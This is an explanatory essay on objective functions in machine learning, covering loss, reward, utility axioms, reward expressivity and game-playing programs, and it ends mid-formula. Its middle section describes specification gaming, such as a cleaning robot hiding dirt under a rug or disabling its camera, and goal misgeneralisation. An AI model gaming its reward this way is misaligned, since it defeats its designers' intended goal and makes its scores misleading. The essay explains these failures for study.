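# Objective functions in machine learning: why systems are built to maximise them, and why real-world goals are hard to specify

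## What is an objective function, and how does a learning system use it?

An objective function is a formula that scores a machine-learning system with a single number. Training is a search for the version of the system with the best score. The programmer writes the formula and supplies examples or a place to practise, and an automatic procedure finds the steps that a programmer of conventional software would have to spell out. Image classifiers, recommendation feeds, Go-playing programs and the language models behind chatbots are all built with some version of this process.

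In chess, the formula can come from the rules, which already define a win. Most work that people want done has no such rules, so designers score something measurable that usually goes along with what they want. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2021) use "specification" to mean conveying to a system what its designers would like it to do. They consider it fairly easy to specify which tiles of an image test contain a traffic light, and much harder to express the nuances of most other intentions mathematically. A large part of AI safety research concerns cases where the formula doesn't match what the designers want.

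### Parameters, loss and the gradient step

A model is a mathematical function that turns an input into a prediction using adjustable numbers called parameters. Changing the parameters changes the prediction for the same input. Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) puts today's largest models at many trillions.

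The objective for a model that makes predictions is usually a loss, a number that gets larger as the predictions get worse. For the traffic-light test, the loss could be the share of tiles that the model gets wrong on a set of old tests. Training changes the parameters a little at a time so that the loss falls.

A model with one parameter is enough to show how. Suppose it predicts a quantity by multiplying its input by w, and the training data consist of one example, where the input is 2 and the correct answer is 6. If w starts at 1, the prediction is 2, which is 4 too low. Take the square of the error as the loss, and the loss is 16. The next thing to compute is the gradient, which is the slope of the loss: how fast it changes as w changes. At w = 1 the slope is −16, so a small increase in w lowers the loss by about sixteen times that amount. The rule for the update is

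new w = old w − η × gradient,

where η, the learning rate, is a small number that the programmer chooses. With η = 0.05, w moves from 1 to 1.8, the prediction rises to 3.6 and the loss drops to 5.76. A second step takes w to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07. Further steps bring w ever closer to 3, where the prediction is exactly right and the slope is zero.

This procedure is called gradient descent. *Math for Deep Learning* (Kneusel, 2022) gives the same update rule for the parameters of a neural network. The gradient contains one slope for each parameter, and the computer adjusts all the parameters at once, usually after averaging the slopes over a batch of examples. The designer's purpose affects these updates only through the loss and the data, so anything the designer cares about that changes neither has no effect on the parameters.

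### Predicting the next word

Training a language model begins with a loss of this kind. The model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33, with the rest spread over other words.

Training compares these probabilities with the word that actually comes next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that word. If the correct word had a probability of 0.2, the loss is −ln 0.2 = 1.61. Gradient descent then adjusts the parameters to make the correct word more probable in that context. If its probability later rises to 0.5, the loss falls to −ln 0.5 = 0.69. A probability of 1 would give a loss of zero, while a probability of 0.01 would give 4.61, so a confident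 wrong guess produces a large loss. Because the probabilities of all the words must add up to 1, raising the correct word's probability lowers the combined probability of the others.

The logarithm is useful because it turns products into sums. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its words, so adding up the loss for each word measures how improbable the whole passage is under the model. For example, if two successive words have probabilities 0.2 and 0.5, their joint probability is 0.1. Their losses are 1.61 and 0.69, which add up to 2.30, or −ln 0.1.

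A minimisation problem can be turned into a maximisation problem by flipping the sign of the objective, as Dive into Deep Learning's *Optimization and Deep Learning* explains. When the loss falls from 1.61 to 0.69, its negative rises from −1.61 to −0.69, so the same parameters that minimise the loss also maximise its negative. Authors use whichever form is convenient. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) presents next-word training as maximising a log-probability. *Select and Improve* (2026) does the same for a later stage of training, and a footnote equates this with minimising the usual loss. Describing machine learning as maximising an objective therefore covers prediction too.

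A model can learn a great deal by lowering its loss. Jurafsky and Martin point out that predicting the last word of "The square root of 4 is" well requires some arithmetic, and that filling in the author of *A Room of One's Own* requires a fact about literature. They also give the example of "The professor said that" followed by "he". If the training text contains that continuation often enough, a model that associates professors with men will have a lower loss than one that does not. The loss measures how well the model fits the text, including parts that nobody would want it to reproduce.

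### Reward and return

In next-word prediction, the text contains the right answer at every step. Few tasks come with such answers. Nobody can list the correct motor command for each moment of a cleaning robot's day, but many people could look at the room afterwards and judge whether it is clean. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning for such cases, where the system acts first and is scored later.

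The system under training is the agent, and everything it interacts with is the environment. At each step the agent receives the state, a description of its current situation, and takes an action. Back come a new state and a reward, which is simply a number. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses actions, these days usually a neural network that gives each available action a probability. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the return is the sum of the rewards in it, with later rewards often counted for less. The objective is the expected return:

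J = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and Σ sums over the steps. E is the average over many episodes, used because both the policy and the environment may involve chance. A policy that earns 10 in half its episodes and 0 in the rest has the same J as one that earns 5 in every episode.

The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2025) gives an example with γ = 0.99: a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the quicker route has the higher return. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. Choosing γ is therefore part of choosing the goal, because it sets how much delay matters.

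In one widely used family of methods, an agent learns without being shown the right action. It tries different actions, and the training procedure makes those that preceded a high return more probable. The update is much like the one for next-word prediction, which raises the log-probability of the correct word, except that it raises the log-probability of each action the agent took, multiplied by a weight that depends on how well the episode went.

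*From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) uses a version that sets the weight by comparing several attempts at the same problem. Each attempt's weight is its return minus the group's average return, all divided by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a sum and gets one right, for returns of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answer gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update then makes the steps of the successful attempt more likely and those of the others less likely.

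This method assigns credit crudely, because every step of a successful attempt gets the same positive weight, including mistakes that happened to do no harm. Over many episodes this tends to average out, since mistakes precede failures more often than successes. A more persistent limitation is that the method can strengthen only behaviour the agent has already tried. Behaviour that random trial and error finds early therefore has an advantage over behaviour that takes a long series of correct moves to discover.

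### How language models combine the two

Developers of current language models use both methods. They first pretrain the model to predict the next word, which gives it most of its knowledge. Post-training usually starts with more prediction, on examples of good answers to instructions, and then moves on to reinforcement learning. In that last stage, the state is the question plus the answer so far, each action is the next token, and the policy is the language model itself. The reward often arrives only when the answer is complete. It may come from a reward model, which is a network trained to predict human judgements, or from an automatic check such as a unit test. The stages can also alternate. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek gave its R1 model a short round of imitation on curated reasoning, then large-scale reinforcement learning, then imitation on the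 model's best outputs so far, then reinforcement learning again.

### The goal, the objective and the behaviour

The intended goal is what the designers want to happen, whether or not anyone has written it down. The specified objective is the function that training optimises, and the resulting behaviour is what the system does after training. Rudner and Toner illustrate the distinction with a robot that moves a mug. The designers want the mug in its new place within a certain time, with nothing broken. They might implement a formula that gives a bonus for distance from other objects and penalties for slowness and for putting the mug in the wrong spot. What the robot does once it is running is separate from both. Rudner and Toner call the three the ideal, design and revealed specification, terms that come from researchers at the AI company DeepMind. According to Analytics India Magazine's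 summary, the researchers also described them as the wishes, the blueprint and the behaviour.

A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of the intended goal. For example, Rudner and Toner describe next-word prediction as a powerful but far from perfect proxy for giving a sensible response to any text.

The standard illustration is a cleaning robot. Its owners want a tidy office, with the rubbish in the bin and everything else where it belongs. No sensor measures that, so the designers mount a camera and give the robot a reward of 1 for every step at which the camera shows no clutter. If an episode lasts 20 steps and putting everything away properly takes 10 of them, the undiscounted return is 10. Pushing everything under a rug takes 2 steps, so the return is 18. Each time the robot tries both, the update described above makes it more likely to use the rug, even though nothing has malfunctioned.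 The robot gets better at the specified objective while getting worse at the intended goal, which is usually called reward hacking or specification gaming.

The example goes back to Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), who imagined in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* an office robot that earns its reward for an environment free of messes. They suggested that it might cover a mess with something it cannot see through, or disable its own vision. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a simulated version with a floor of 25 squares, four patches of dirt and a bin. The agent could carry dirt to the bin or lay a rug over it, and the reward came from a sensor that counted squares without visible dirt. After training, the agent scored close to the maximum on the sensor but put no dirt in the bin. Osei observes that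 random exploration finds the rug easily because covering dirt takes one action, while carrying it to the bin takes a sequence of actions. This is one preprint with one floor plan, and Osei designed the loophole on purpose, so it is evidence that the mechanism works as described, but not of how often it occurs elsewhere.

A proxy can be inaccurate without doing this kind of damage. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), by Joar Skalse and colleagues, also uses a cleaning robot as an example, in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose cleaning these rooms is worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, respectively, and the designer simplifies by giving a reward of 1 for each. The rewards are inaccurate, but they never reverse the owner's preference between two options, because cleaning more rooms is always better by both measures. Now suppose the kitchen is worth 3. The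 owner would rather have the kitchen alone cleaned (3) than the attic and bedroom together (2.5), but the proxy gives 1 for the kitchen and 2 for the pair. In this setting, a proxy is hackable when one set of rooms has the higher true value and another has the higher proxy score.

Bad behaviour can also arise when the objective is right. Amodei and colleagues distinguish a wrong objective, which leads to harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data, from a correct objective that the system has learned badly, for instance from too little data. The score helps to distinguish these cases. If a robot leaves cups on the floor and gets a low score, it has not learned its task, and more or better training may fix the problem. If it hides the cups and gets a high score, more training on the same reward will only make it better at hiding them. Training scores are less useful for detecting goal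 misgeneralisation, in which a system does well in training but competently pursues a different goal in new situations. DeepMind (2022) stresses that this can happen even when the specification is correct.

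## Why is machine intelligence described as maximising one number?

Loss and return are both single numbers, partly for a practical reason. Gradient descent moves each parameter up or down, so it needs a single measure of which direction is better. Suppose a model with one parameter, w, predicts 2w and has to serve two users. The right answer is 6 for the first user and 2 for the second. At w = 2 the prediction is 4 and both squared errors are 4. The slope of the loss is −8 for the first user and +8 for the second, so any small change that helps one user hurts the other. If the programmer adds the two losses with equal weight, w stays at 2. If the first user's loss counts three times as much, w settles at 2.5. Someone has to choose the weights before training can begin, and the weighted sum of the losses is again a single loss.

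Developers face the same problem when they compare finished systems. If one model scores 90% on arithmetic and 60% on translation, and another scores 80% and 75%, neither is better at both, so choosing between them means deciding how much translation matters relative to arithmetic. A formula can also score attempts without a person, and a training run may need scores for millions of attempts, far more than anyone could judge by hand.

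A method that needs only a score can also transfer easily from one task to another. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games. Earlier researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames in Go as separate problems with separate objectives, and had great trouble fitting the parts together. AlphaZero received a reward of 0 until the final step, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. The same algorithm also learned chess and shogi.

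The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, calls this framework the "standard model" of AI: people define the objective and the machine does the rest. He points out that control theorists likewise minimise cost functions, statisticians minimise expected loss, and economists maximise utility, welfare or profit. Russell traces the idea back to Aristotle, who wrote that we deliberate about means and take the end as given. In 1662 Arnauld proposed choosing the action with the highest expected value, and in 1738 Daniel Bernoulli replaced money with a person's own valuation of it, which he called utility. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern turned these ideas into axioms in 1944. Their theorem is the main reason to think that using one number is convenient and could also be enough in principle.

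### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The theorem is about preferences between gambles, where a gamble is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) illustrates its four axioms with an apple, a banana and some chocolate. Suppose a person likes the apple best and the chocolate least.

- Completeness: given any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Liking an apple and a banana equally is fine, but having no view about how they compare is not.
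- Transitivity: someone who prefers the apple to the banana and the banana to the chocolate also prefers the apple to the chocolate. A person whose preferences ran in a circle might pay a little for each swap and end up with the fruit they started with.
- Independence: someone who prefers the apple to the banana also prefers a coin toss for apple or chocolate to a coin toss for banana or chocolate. Tails brings chocolate in both cases, so only heads should affect the choice.
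- Continuity: there is some probability at which a gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as a banana for certain.

If a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function u that gives every option a number. The person prefers whichever option has the higher number, and the utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Conversely, anyone whose preferences fit such a function satisfies the axioms.

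*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) shows how to build the utility function. The best outcome, the apple, has a utility of 1, and the worst, the chocolate, has a utility of 0. The utility of any outcome in between is its break-even probability, which continuity guarantees exists. If the person is indifferent between a banana and a 70% chance of an apple (with chocolate otherwise), the banana has a utility of 0.7.

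The person can now compare a certain banana with a gamble that gives a 50% chance of an apple, 20% of a banana and 30% of chocolate. By independence, replacing the banana in the gamble with its equivalent, a 70% chance of an apple, would leave the person just as happy. The total chance of an apple is then 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.64. A certain banana is as good as a 0.7 chance, so the person should take the banana. Every option reduces in this way to a chance of getting the best outcome, and that chance is its utility. The choice of 1 and 0 as the utilities of the best and worst outcomes is arbitrary, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

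Maximising expected utility is compatible with caution about money. If someone prefers £400 for certain to an even chance of £1,000, their utility for £400 is more than half their utility for £1,000 (counting no gain as zero). But some kinds of caution break the axioms. In the best-known example, the economist Maurice Allais asked people to choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing (the amounts vary between accounts). Many take the certain million. Asked to choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, many of the same people choose the chance of $5 million. The second pair is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from each option, so by independence anyone who prefers the certain million should also prefer the 11% chance of $1 million.

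Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, cite Allais as evidence that the axioms exclude some attitudes to risk that people may reasonably hold. Bowling and colleagues respond to the wider evidence of human irrationality by separating the goals people would state from how they behave when pursuing them. That defence is fair if people would correct their answers once they saw the conflict, but weaker for those who understand the conflict and still want the certain million.

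### From one choice to a stream of rewards

Choosing a fruit takes one decision, but a robot may make thousands in a day. Reinforcement learning deals with this by adding up rewards. In 2004 Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, proposed the reward hypothesis, which says that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a number the agent receives (quoted in full in Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*).

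Bowling and colleagues worked out the conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, where a history is the full sequence of events and the agent's actions. The four axioms already give every history a utility, so one could define the reward for each step as the change in utility from that step, and the rewards would add up to the right total.

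But the reward for a step would then depend on everything before it. If ten different things can happen at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ histories to score. Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, so the same ten possibilities need only ten numbers.

A Markov reward exists only if the preferences also satisfy a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. Take two possible futures, A and B, and a step t that could come before either of them. Under the axiom, putting t first multiplies the difference in value between A and B by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on t:

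u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

Here t·A means t followed by A. If A is worth 10 and B is worth 4, a step with γ(t) = 0.5 shrinks the gap from 6 to 3. A γ of 1 leaves the gap as it was. In that case, someone with equal chances of a wonderful holiday and a dull one would not care which of the two started a day late. (Bowling and colleagues state the axiom in terms of gambles, so that it is a condition on preferences and does not presuppose any numbers.)

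The familiar form of the objective follows almost at once. Let B be the empty history, in which nothing further happens, and set its utility to 0. Then u(t·B) is the value of the step t by itself, which we can call r(t). Writing h for A and rearranging gives

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

The value of a history is therefore the reward for its first step plus the discounted value of the rest. Applying this rule repeatedly gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃) + …. This sum is the return used in reinforcement learning, except that the discount can vary from step to step.

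Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences have this form if and only if they satisfy all five axioms. On their reading of "goals and purposes", the reward hypothesis therefore holds for exactly the goals that meet the axioms. The preferences can belong to a designer instead of the agent. The rewards then come from the designer's observations, which may include things the agent cannot see.

The fifth axiom is restrictive because γ(t) is never negative, so an earlier event can weaken or remove a preference between two futures but cannot reverse it. Everyday preferences often do reverse. For example, someone who normally chooses fish for dinner may choose meat after having fish for lunch. The usual remedy is to include lunch in the description of the current situation, so that "fish after fish" and "fish after meat" count as different steps with different rewards.

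### A goal that no Markov reward can express

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example in which this kind of reversal means that no possible reward can express the goal. There are two states and two actions, and the agent should take a different action in each state, but it doesn't matter which action goes with which state.

A simple example shows why this is impossible. A robot passes through room 1 and then room 2. In each room it can leave the lamp on or off, and its owner wants exactly one lamp on. A Markov reward can depend only on the room and what the robot does there, so there are four numbers to choose: a and b for on and off in room 1, and c and d for on and off in room 2.

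| Lamps left on | Return | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Room 1 only | a + d | Yes |
| Room 2 only | b + c | Yes |
| Both | a + c | No |
| Neither | b + d | No |

The two acceptable returns add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable policies therefore cannot both score higher than the unacceptable ones, whatever the numbers are. If the acceptable policies tie for first place, all four policies tie. Discounting the second room only rescales c and d, so it doesn't change this result.

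Giving the robot memory solves the problem. If its state in room 2 includes whether the first lamp is on, the designer can give a reward of 1 for doing the opposite there. Bowling and colleagues note that later work by Abel and others resolves the original example by extending the state in this way. But if the designer leaves the first lamp out of the state, adjusting the rewards can't make up for it.

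To test whether such tasks are rare, Abel and colleagues generated 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of several settings, using small worlds that typically had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward. The share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets of policies are a poor sample of what people want, so these shares are weak evidence about real tasks, but they show that the lamp problem is not an isolated case. A more natural example from the same paper is a robot on a grid that should keep moving in one direction, whichever direction it picks.

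Other ways of writing goals can express the lamp pattern but have their own limits. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that reward machines, which add a small memory to the reward function, can express it. Linear temporal logic, in which a designer writes formulas about what must happen eventually or always, can express it too. But the paper also gives an ordering of policies that a Markov reward can express and temporal logic cannot.

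### "Reward is enough"

Sutton's hypothesis is about which goals a reward can express. Silver and colleagues, including Sutton, go further and propose that intelligence and all its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. A squirrel that tries to minimise its hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and keep other animals from stealing them. It would develop perception, memory and social skill because each helps with that goal.

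Silver and colleagues think the choice of reward may matter surprisingly little. Suppose an agent gets +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might need to understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help, and perhaps set up a corporation. The researchers conjecture that an agent learning by trial and error in a rich enough environment could become generally intelligent, but they make no guarantee about how much experience it would need. Their practical evidence comes from board games, Atari games and robotic gripping, which they concede are much narrower than the natural world.

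TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) dismisses the claim as so vague that it is almost meaningless, and complains that Silver and colleagues repeat it instead of giving specific evidence. Glukhov (2022) argues that the claim derives from Homo economicus, the self-interested calculator of economic theory, and largely repeats radical behaviourism, which explained behaviour by rewards and punishments. Silver and colleagues had anticipated the comparison with behaviourism, and answered that a reinforcement-learning agent can build and use internal states.

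The charge of vagueness is harder to answer, because almost any successful behaviour looks like reward maximisation if one can choose the reward after seeing the behaviour. The conjecture about trial-and-error learning is easier to test, but today's language models don't settle it, because their training combines reinforcement learning with next-word prediction. Silver and colleagues thought that prediction alone could not be enough, since it provides no principle for choosing actions, but the success of the combination doesn't show that reward alone would have been enough.

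Even if the hypothesis is right, it doesn't help us choose a goal. If rewarding a system for collecting pebbles is enough to make it intelligent, we can infer very little from its intelligence about whether the reward was worth pursuing.

### More than one objective

Silver and colleagues argue that a single reward can represent several objectives as a weighted combination. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that weighted sums miss some good compromises. Suppose a driverless taxi has three routes that score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for comfort and speed. If comfort has weight w and speed has weight 1 − w, the routes score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two always scores at least 5, so no choice of weights selects the balanced route, though a passenger who dislikes both rough and slow rides might well prefer it. Tossing a coin between the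 extreme routes would average 5 on each measure, but any single trip would still score 0 for either comfort or speed.

The best reply is that one number can still capture the passenger's preference if the designer replaces the weighted sum with another formula, such as the lower of the two scores. This reply is less convincing when comfort and speed scores add up over a journey, because the lower of two totals is not a sum of rewards for individual steps. The designer would have to keep running totals in the taxi's state, much like the memory of the first lamp.

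Absolute priorities are a more serious difficulty. Suppose a taxi company puts avoiding crashes ahead of everything else and considers speed only to break ties. It prefers a fast, safe trip to a slow, safe one, and either of them to a crash. Continuity requires some gamble between the fast trip and the crash to be exactly as good as the slow trip. But any chance of a crash makes the gamble worse than the slow trip, and with no chance of a crash the gamble is just the fast trip, which is better. There is no break-even point, so no utility function can represent the priority. A defender of single numbers can answer that nobody really lives by such a rule, because every trip carries some risk of a crash and a company that followed the rule would never run its taxis. A very large penalty for crashes comes closer to what people do.

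Limits on averages conflict with independence instead. Suppose a company wants as much profit as possible while keeping the average delay to 10 minutes or less. Plan A brings in 5 units of profit with a 10-minute delay, and plan B brings in 8 with a 15-minute delay. The company prefers A because B exceeds the limit. Now suppose the company runs its chosen plan on a random half of its days and closes on the rest, with no profit and no delay. Plan A then averages 2.5 units and 5 minutes, and plan B averages 4 units and 7.5 minutes. Both are within the limit, so the company prefers B for its higher profit. Mixing the same alternative into both plans has reversed the company's preference, which independence rules out. Bowling and colleagues construct a similar example and conclude that such goals don't always fit their account of what a goal is.

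Vamplew and colleagues prefer to give agents several separate rewards, since a single reward is the special case of a list with one entry. Miura (2023) proves in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that, apart from degenerate cases, rewards with several components can pick out any set of deterministic policies. The lamp task becomes easy with two rewards, one counting the lamps that are on and the other counting those that are off, and a requirement that both totals be at least 1. Bowling and colleagues point out that preferences with this extra flexibility break at least one axiom. The two sides disagree about whether the fault is in the preferences or in the axioms.

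Vamplew and colleagues also point out that animals have separate drives, such as hunger, thirst and avoiding pain, even if evolution selects for reproductive success alone. Pain calls for an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days. An animal can only do one thing at a time, so its brain must settle conflicts between these drives somehow, but that doesn't mean it converts them all to one fixed scale.

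### Values that resist comparison

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan raise a different objection, which is that writing down a reward assumes completeness, meaning that any two outcomes can be compared. Some philosophers, including Ruth Chang, have questioned whether values such as happiness and justice can always be ranked against each other. The problem may also arise with everyday experiences, such as a walk on the beach and breakfast. Similarly, a stick is not greater or smaller than a billiard ball until someone says whether to compare mass or length.

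A person who can't choose between the walk and the breakfast may not be indifferent between them. Philosophers test for indifference by slightly improving one option, such as by adding an extra cup of coffee to the breakfast. If the two were exactly equal in value, the person should then prefer the breakfast. Often the person still can't choose, which suggests that the two were never equal.

The best answer to this objection is that a machine has to do something in every situation, so its designer has to settle every comparison, and a machine that always chooses consistently will behave as if it had a complete ranking. But being forced to choose doesn't show that one option was better. A designer who puts a number on justice is making a moral judgement that others could dispute, and the people affected may never learn that anyone made it. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan don't want to abandon rewards,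 but they ask researchers to know what the axioms exclude and to stay open to other ways of describing goals. Abel also co-authored both the lamp-type counterexample and the five-axiom theorem, so the criticism comes from people who helped to develop the theory.

For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. By their count, 87% used utility maximisation, 82% treated preferences as a stand-in for values, and 79% never defined or described values. They argue that this approach commits the field to treating values as individual, static and reducible to a single dimension. They would like researchers to draw on anthropology and philosophy, which describe values in their social setting.

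These percentages should be read with some caution. Smart and colleagues found the papers by following citations from four influential ones, most of them about training models on human preferences, so a high rate of utility maximisation was likely from the start. They call it unsurprising. Their annotators also disagreed fairly often. They agreed 84% of the time on whether a paper used utility maximisation, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, averaged only 0.37 (1 would be perfect agreement). For whether a paper defined values, it was 0.22.

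A defender of utility theory can reply that the theorem implies very little of this picture. A utility function can rank histories by how well a community fares, by whether people keep their promises, or by standards that change with the circumstances, as long as the histories record those circumstances. This defends the theorem, but it does little to justify the practice that Smart and colleagues describe, in which researchers collect choices between pairs of answers and treat them as a record of what people value.

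### From existence to a written objective

Even for goals that satisfy all five axioms, the theorems derive the number from preferences that somebody must first supply. Building a utility function for three foods took one break-even probability, and each further outcome needs another. Bowling and colleagues have an efficient algorithm for constructing a reward, but its input is the preference relation, which designers find hard to state.

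The algorithms of Abel and colleagues have the same limitation, because the designer has to know which policies are acceptable. Given a list of those policies and an exact model of the environment, the algorithms quickly find a suitable reward or report that none exists. One test case was a textbook world of four squares by three. One square is a wall and two end the episode, one with a goal and the other with fire. The agent picks one of four moves in each of the remaining nine squares, so there are 4⁹ = 262,144 possible policies.

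The agent in this world sometimes slips sideways, and the two policies chosen as acceptable were extremely cautious near the fire. Abel and colleagues compared their algorithm's reward with the obvious one a person might write by hand, +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire. Agents trained on the algorithm's reward learned an acceptable policy. Agents trained on the obvious reward learned policies that, on average, differed slightly from the acceptable ones. The difference was small, but it appeared in a world with only eleven open squares and rules that the designers knew completely.

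Knowing the rules matters because a reward that works in one environment may not work in another. Abel and colleagues prove that for some tasks, each of several environments has a suitable reward, but no single reward works in all of them. They also recall an observation by Michael Littman and others that it is hard to set a sensible penalty for scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. A household robot's reward would need many such penalties.

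Russell thinks that the standard model works in artificial settings such as a simulated chessboard, but that there is very little chance of specifying objectives completely and correctly in the real world. In his view, the mistake was to take a definition of intelligence that suits people, who are entitled to pursue their own objectives, and apply it to machines, which ought to pursue ours. His proposed replacement still has the machine maximise the satisfaction of human preferences, but the machine starts out uncertain about what they are, so the approach doesn't assume that designers can write the objective down in advance.

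## Why are chess and Go easy to specify?

Russell uses the simulated chessboard as an example of a setting that suits the standard model. Chess also shows how stating a goal differs from finding a way to reach it, though the two are easy to confuse. Anyone who knows the rules can state the goal of chess in a sentence, but almost fifty years passed between the first detailed plan for a chess program and a computer's victory over the world champion in 1997.

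In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the mathematician Claude Shannon described chess as a good first project for machines that might later translate languages or orchestrate melodies, partly because its allowed moves and ultimate goal, checkmate, are "sharply defined". He expected solutions to such problems to range from good to bad rather than being simply right or wrong. Chess moves also range from good to bad, but nobody needs to judge the result of a game.

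### An exact result and a rough guide

Chess has no dice or hidden cards, so with correct play every position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. An exact evaluation function f(P) would give a position P the value +1 if it is a win for the machine, 0 if it is a draw and −1 if it is a loss. A machine that could compute f would play perfectly by looking one move ahead and choosing the move that leads to the position with the highest value.

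For the matchstick game Nim, there is a simple function that computes which player is winning from the position alone. Players take turns removing any number of matches from one pile, and whoever takes the last match wins. The function uses the number of ones in each column when the pile sizes are written in binary, one above another. If every count is even, the player about to move is losing. Otherwise, that player is winning. Piles of 3, 4 and 5 are 011, 100 and 101, with two, one and two ones in the columns, so the player to move is winning. Taking two matches from the first pile leaves 001, 100 and 101. The counts are now two, zero and two, so the opponent is losing.

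Nobody has a formula like this for chess. In principle, a computer could work backwards from every possible ending, but a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side multiplies the possibilities by about a thousand, and a 40-move game has around 10¹²⁰ variations. Shannon calculated that a machine checking one variation per microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

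He therefore proposed a second, approximate evaluation function:

f = 200ΔK + 9ΔQ + 5ΔR + 3(ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP − 0.5(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1ΔM + …

Here Δ means White's total minus Black's, so ΔQ is +1 if White has one more queen than Black. K, Q, R, B, N and P stand for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D, S and I stand for doubled, backward and isolated pawns, which are hard to defend, and M is the number of legal moves a side has. The king is worth 200, more than everything else combined, so no amount of material makes up for checkmate.

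Suppose White has an extra rook, while Black has an extra bishop and an extra pawn. The material count is 5 − 3 − 1 = +1, which favours White. If White also has two doubled pawns and five fewer legal moves than Black, the score drops by 1 for the pawns and 0.5 for the moves, to −0.5, which slightly favours Black.

This function is a proxy, and it can be badly wrong in some positions. If White's queen takes a defended pawn, the score rises by 1, but once Black recaptures, it is 8 lower than before the exchange. A player may also sacrifice a queen to force checkmate, which lowers the score by 9 in a position whose exact value is +1. Shannon proposed looking several moves ahead, assuming that the opponent always picks the reply that is worst for the machine, and applying the formula only in positions where no exchange is under way. In his example, White has three possible moves, which are worth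 +1, −7 and −6 after Black's best replies, so White plays the first.

The errors are tolerable because the estimates can still be checked against the exact results of games. Shannon called some of his coefficients rough estimates, and suggested that a higher-level program could vary them and keep the values that won the most games. If a program that scores knights at 3 wins 600 out of 1,000 games against an otherwise identical program that scores them at 4, then 3 is the better value for that program, even if nobody knows what a knight is really worth.

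Beal and Smith later gave the pieces random values and let a program improve them by playing against itself, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). Stockfish, the leading chess program of 2016, still used a weighted sum like Shannon's, but with many more terms, and with weights that its programmers had set partly by hand and partly automatically.

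In Go, two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and the one who controls more of the board wins. This goal is about as easy to state as checkmate, but rules of thumb for reaching it are much harder to find. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, explains that no scientist managed to write successful ones, so programs had to learn from game records or from playing against themselves.

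### Learning from the result alone

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero started with no evaluation formula and no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a training loop that AlphaZero later used, with small changes, for chess and shogi.

1. A neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each move, p, and a single number, v, which predicts how the game will end. Its parameters start at random, so both outputs are useless at first.
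2. Before each move, a search explores possible continuations, 1,600 of them in AlphaGo Zero and 800 in AlphaZero's training. It favours moves that look promising according to the network and moves that it has seldom tried. The share of the search that goes to each move gives a new set of probabilities, π, which usually favours stronger moves than p does.
3. The program chooses moves for both sides using π until the game ends. The rules then give the result, z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. AlphaZero also uses 0 for a draw.
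4. Gradient descent adjusts the network's parameters using positions from these games, and the updated network plays the next ones.

The loss for each position is

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

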